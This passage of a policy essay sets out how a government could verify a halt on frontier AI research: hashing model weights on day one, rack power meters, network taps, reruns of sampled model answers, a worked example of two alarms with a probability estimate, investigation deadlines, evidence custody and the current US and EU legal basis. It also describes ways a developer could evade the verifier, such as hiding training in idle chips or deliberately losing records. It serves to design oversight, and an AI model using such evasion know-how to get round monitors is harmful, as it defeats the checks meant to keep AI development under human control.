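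| Later years | Accelerators with permits or programmable rules | The new chips ran only approved models | Old accelerators that nobody can monitor |

### The first month

The halt order should reach the cloud provider and the developer at the same time, since the provider can cut off researchers' access and copy its own records without their help. The developer's engineers will need a few hours to save the state of running jobs, and the verifier hashes each set of weights as they save it. This preserves months of the developer's work and gives the verifier a list of the models that existed that day. If a model turns up later with a hash that isn't on the list, the developer either hid it or made it after the halt began.

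Electricians then disconnect the research racks. If they can't reach a cluster immediately, the verifier can unplug its outside network links, but this is only evidence that no results left by cable. A training run could continue inside the cluster for weeks, so isolation is a stopgap for a day or two.

At this stage, the government has to trust the developer's account of how it serves customers. It can reduce the risk by forbidding changes to the models that customers use, except for emergency fixes to security flaws.

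Fitting meters is likely to be slow. With eight accelerators to a server and four servers to a rack, the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier examples fill 3,125 racks. Ten crews that each fit and seal ten meters a day would need about 31 working days. If 60,000 of the accelerators serve customers, the crews could start with those racks and finish them in just under four weeks. Disconnected racks can wait because they need only a seal and regular visits.

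The racks that stay off also pose a risk. In *Plan A*, a list of open research questions from the AI Futures Project, Larsen (2026) reports Tom Davidson's objection that a regime which keeps a lot of compute away from research accumulates "dry tinder", because developers could quickly redirect that compute if the regime broke down. In the example, if a court struck down the order on a Friday, developers could have 40,000 accelerators back on research by Monday. Storing the racks' power leads at another site would delay this by a few days.

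Larsen's project also gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an AI-driven acceleration of research about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If that carried over to one company, a developer that kept a tenth of its research accelerators might still do research at a sixth of its previous pace. The supervised cluster therefore has to be much smaller than a tenth of the developer's research accelerators. The 500 accelerators suggested earlier are 0.5% of the example site.

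### Taps, new chips and the published estimates

Nobody knows how long it would take to build and install the taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes hashing all of a data center's traffic, estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus cheap parts. This estimate excludes mass production and the months that a hostile team should spend trying to break the device. Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps and reruns on one rack of H200s, while the example site would need taps on about 330 pods of 300 accelerators each. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, some fibre links would also need new transceivers, the parts that convert electrical signals into light, although the industry is already moving towards a suitable type.

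Estimates for a whole system are longer:

- The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative rates rules on data-center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, and elsewhere says "within a few years". Its scheme needs special-purpose hardware in the data centers, and another data center that both sides have checked.
- AI 2040 assumes one to two years of development, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the scenario.
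- Baker and colleagues give no date, but think a state could probably circumvent the chip, tap and sensor methods until research has advanced substantially.
- The weeks or months that Cankaya allows for deployment are a requirement he sets for his design, and no one has yet shown that the design meets it.

These are all specialists' judgements about rival states, not construction schedules. A domestic regulator might be quicker because it could drop some of the most expensive precautions, such as equipment from three separate supply chains. It seems reasonable to expect working taps on a few pods within six months of a serious start, and on a whole site after a year or more.

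The cost figures are no more certain. Cankaya guesses that politicians and companies would accept a cost of at most 10% of the price of the hardware, and ideally 1%. Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s implies a price of about $30,000 per accelerator. At that price, the example site's accelerators cost $3 billion, so the ceiling is $30 million to $300 million. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year for all its work. At $300 million, equipping one site would use up more than three years of that budget, so the developer would probably have to pay.

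The voluntary pauses companies now discuss are too short for this schedule. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day limit on using a new model for capabilities research hopelessly inadequate. That limit would also expire before inspectors finished counting the chips. Amodei's outline for legislation suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). That is long enough to take an inventory and install meters, but probably not to install taps. Because the wait would recur with each powerful new model, a government could install the equipment once, before the first wait, and leave it in place.

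### A mismatch and a gap in the same week

Suppose a halt is in its second year. At the example site, 40,000 accelerators are disconnected and 60,000 serve an approved model, X, with meters on the racks and taps on the pods. One day, the verifier sees two alarms.

The first alarm comes from the reruns. The verifier checks 3,000 records a day, and one of last week's 21,000 has failed. The answer in that record is 600 tokens long, and model X would have chosen a different token at 48 positions, or 8%. Honest reruns usually differ at fewer than 2% of positions.

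The second alarm comes from the chip-hour account. In a week, 60,000 accelerators supply 10.08 million chip-hours, and the developer can't explain 2% of them, or 201,600. The unexplained share at this site is usually 0.5%, so this is about 151,200 chip-hours more than normal. That would be enough for roughly 80 to 190 experiments the size of GPT-2's training run.

Neither alarm proves much. If one honest answer in 10,000 fails because of a memory error or a wrong log entry, the verifier should expect about two failures a week. As for the gap, suppose one this large appears in one honest week in 20 and in half of the weeks when a developer cheats. If the verifier had put the chance of cheating in any given week at 1%, it should now put it at

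$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 9\%.$$

That is enough to justify questions but far too little for an accusation.

The verifier then looks at where the alarms came from. The unusual hours all belong to 225 servers, with 1,800 accelerators, between noon on Tuesday and midnight on Friday. The tap records show that the failed answer came from one of the same pods on Wednesday. Those servers are 3% of the hardware in use, and that period covers half the week, so an unrelated failure would occur on those servers in that period only about 1.5% of the time. Two separate accidents are therefore unlikely, but one accident could easily have caused both alarms.

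| Deadline | Question | Records the verifier demands | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Does the mismatch repeat on a second machine? | The stored request, answer, seed and settings | Faulty memory in the checking machine |
| Day 2 | Were the 1,800 accelerators busy? | Rack-meter readings, utilization logs, tap hashes | A log server that stopped recording |
| Day 4 | What changed at noon on Tuesday? | Software change records, repair tickets, staff rosters | An update or a failed switch |
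| Day 7 | Does the explanation cover the missing hours? | All stored traffic from those pods, 300 more answers to rerun | Ordinary customer traffic that nobody logged |
| Day 14 | What else ran there, and who knew? | Disk images, program files, sworn interviews | A mistake that several people and records confirm |

In the innocent version, engineers installed new serving software on those pods at noon on Tuesday. The software used the wrong sampling temperature, which caused the mismatch, and it broke the program that reports to the scheduler log. The developer could invent this explanation afterwards, so the verifier tests each part. The change request is already in the hash chain, dated the week before. The verifier reruns the failed answer and 300 others with the faulty setting, and they all match the recorded answers. The stored traffic shows the pods sent out 92% as many tokens as in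 the same hours a week earlier, which explains about 139,000 of the missing chip-hours. The remainder falls to about 0.6%, and the verifier records a fault. The developer may still have broken a rule if the order required notice of software changes.

In the other version, the engineers give the same explanation and the change request is real. But the pods sent out only 30% of the previous week's traffic while their rack meters read close to full load. About 106,000 chip-hours are still unaccounted for, equal to 1,260 accelerators running for the whole three and a half days. Even this could be explained by a bug that kept otherwise idle chips busy. The verifier moves on to disk images and interviews, and takes the pods out of service in the meantime. They are 3% of the serving capacity, so most customers wouldn't notice.

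### When a fault becomes a finding

Cankaya calls for an investigation procedure but hasn't written one, and he asks readers which methods from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control would carry over. The deadlines above are therefore only one possible version. Without fixed deadlines, a developer could keep offering new explanations for months, and the verifier would need time to test each one.

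The order should separate a failure to account for the machines from a finding of prohibited research. A developer that hasn't produced the disk images by the end of day 14 has broken its duty to keep records, whatever the reason. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a party which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and that a rule can make the refusal itself an offence. A finding of prohibited research should require more direct evidence, such as weights that aren't on the first-day list, a training program on one of the disks, or an engineer's testimony.

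If the fine for losing records is $10 million and the secret research is worth $1 billion, a cheating developer will lose the records on purpose. Larger fines would help, but they would also hit an honest company whose log server failed. It may be better to apply the draft treaty's default, which is to switch off accelerators whose work nobody can explain and keep them off until they pass inspection. The government wouldn't have to prove intent, and an honest developer would lose only some capacity for a few weeks.

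The people who do the reruns shouldn't also decide penalties. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement. In a domestic case, the inspectors could report the facts to a separate official, whose decision the developer could challenge in court.

### Who runs the equipment and who sees the data

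When there is no alarm, the verifier needs to hold only hashes, meter readings, the inventory and the logs. After an alarm, it can see more, in the order given in the table. It first examines one disputed record inside the isolated room, and moves on to disk images only if the discrepancy is serious and persistent. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and an order should extend the same penalty to contractors.

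It is less clear who should operate the equipment. The quickest choice would be the outside evaluators who have begun working inside the companies. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei's proposal would give them access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and let them publish their findings subject to limited restrictions. Their access so far has been narrower, which thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* attributes partly to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile and partisan commentary, claims that Anthropic's investors, founders and associates control the institutions that would do the auditing. The commentary overstates the case, but a government could easily remove the suspicion by choosing the operators itself and excluding anyone with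 recent funding from a developer or its investors.

The equipment needs guarding no matter who runs it. Cankaya would monitor the building's perimeter, the tap cabling, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Sensors would detect suspicious radio or sound signals and transmit only an alarm. Inspectors would also open a random sample of components and seals. To make bribery harder, he suggests using teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

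The evidence also has to survive until a trial, which might come years later. The developer, the verifier and a neutral custodian such as a court-appointed firm could each keep a copy of the hashes, so that none of them could alter the record alone. In American federal courts, Rule of Evidence 902(14) already lets a qualified person certify a copy of electronic data by digital identification, usually a matching hash, without a witness having to appear. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

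Physical parts are easier to overlook as evidence. If the developer blames a faulty accelerator for a mismatch, the verifier should keep the card, because a technician would otherwise send it back to the manufacturer. The only customer data the developer should keep until the case closes is the sampled requests and anything under dispute.

### What the law allows today

No federal statute specifically lets an American agency halt a company's AI research or put meters in its data centers. The nearest existing power is in the Defense Production Act. The 2023 order on reporting large training runs, since revoked, relied on that Act. Section 705 lets the president require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but only for the purposes of the Act, and most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it. A developer would probably argue in court that stopping research is unrelated to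 defense production. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file reports on their business practices. A search warrant requires evidence of a crime, and AI research is not a crime.

80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* suggests that Congress hold hearings at which company staff would state under oath which models they are training and how much compute they are using. Their answers would give a verifier a baseline for the chip-hour account, but no right to check it.

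State laws mostly concern disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models. It also protects whistleblowers. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, but the law does not authorise anyone to inspect a cluster or stop a job. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Thezvi is sceptical of these frameworks because Anthropic wrote one for SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company can submit one document for the law and work from another.

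The European Union has stronger powers, but over a narrower subject. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and a halt would mostly cover that work.

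The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies would adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei sees the accord as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A voluntary agreement gives inspectors no right to enter a data center if its owner later refuses.

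Amodei's second essay comes closer to a legal basis for a halt than any of these. According to Hot Air's list of the essay's principles, the government could block a model's internal training and use, as well as its release, if the risk were unacceptable and the government followed a defined administrative process. Red-teamers would also test how well companies protect their weights and algorithmic secrets. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. But he calls the essay an early outline. The three bills he supports by name, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, concern exports and wouldn't give anyone access to a domestic cluster.

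A more drastic bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Such a ban would need checks on clusters at least as much as a temporary halt would.

Any strong AI bill will have difficulty getting enough votes in the new Congress. By 80,000 Hours' count, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. 80,000 Hours thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but doubts that a supermajority would support rules strong enough to matter. It sees better prospects for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and money for CAISI, perhaps attached to the annual defence bill. It also urges people to draft stronger laws now in case another incident like the Hugging Face attack changes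 minds.

For a halt, such a draft would need to grant a right to enter data centers and fit meters and taps, require cloud providers to preserve and hand over records, and set deadlines for explaining discrepancies. It should also take effect before any halt, so that the equipment is already running when the government needs it.
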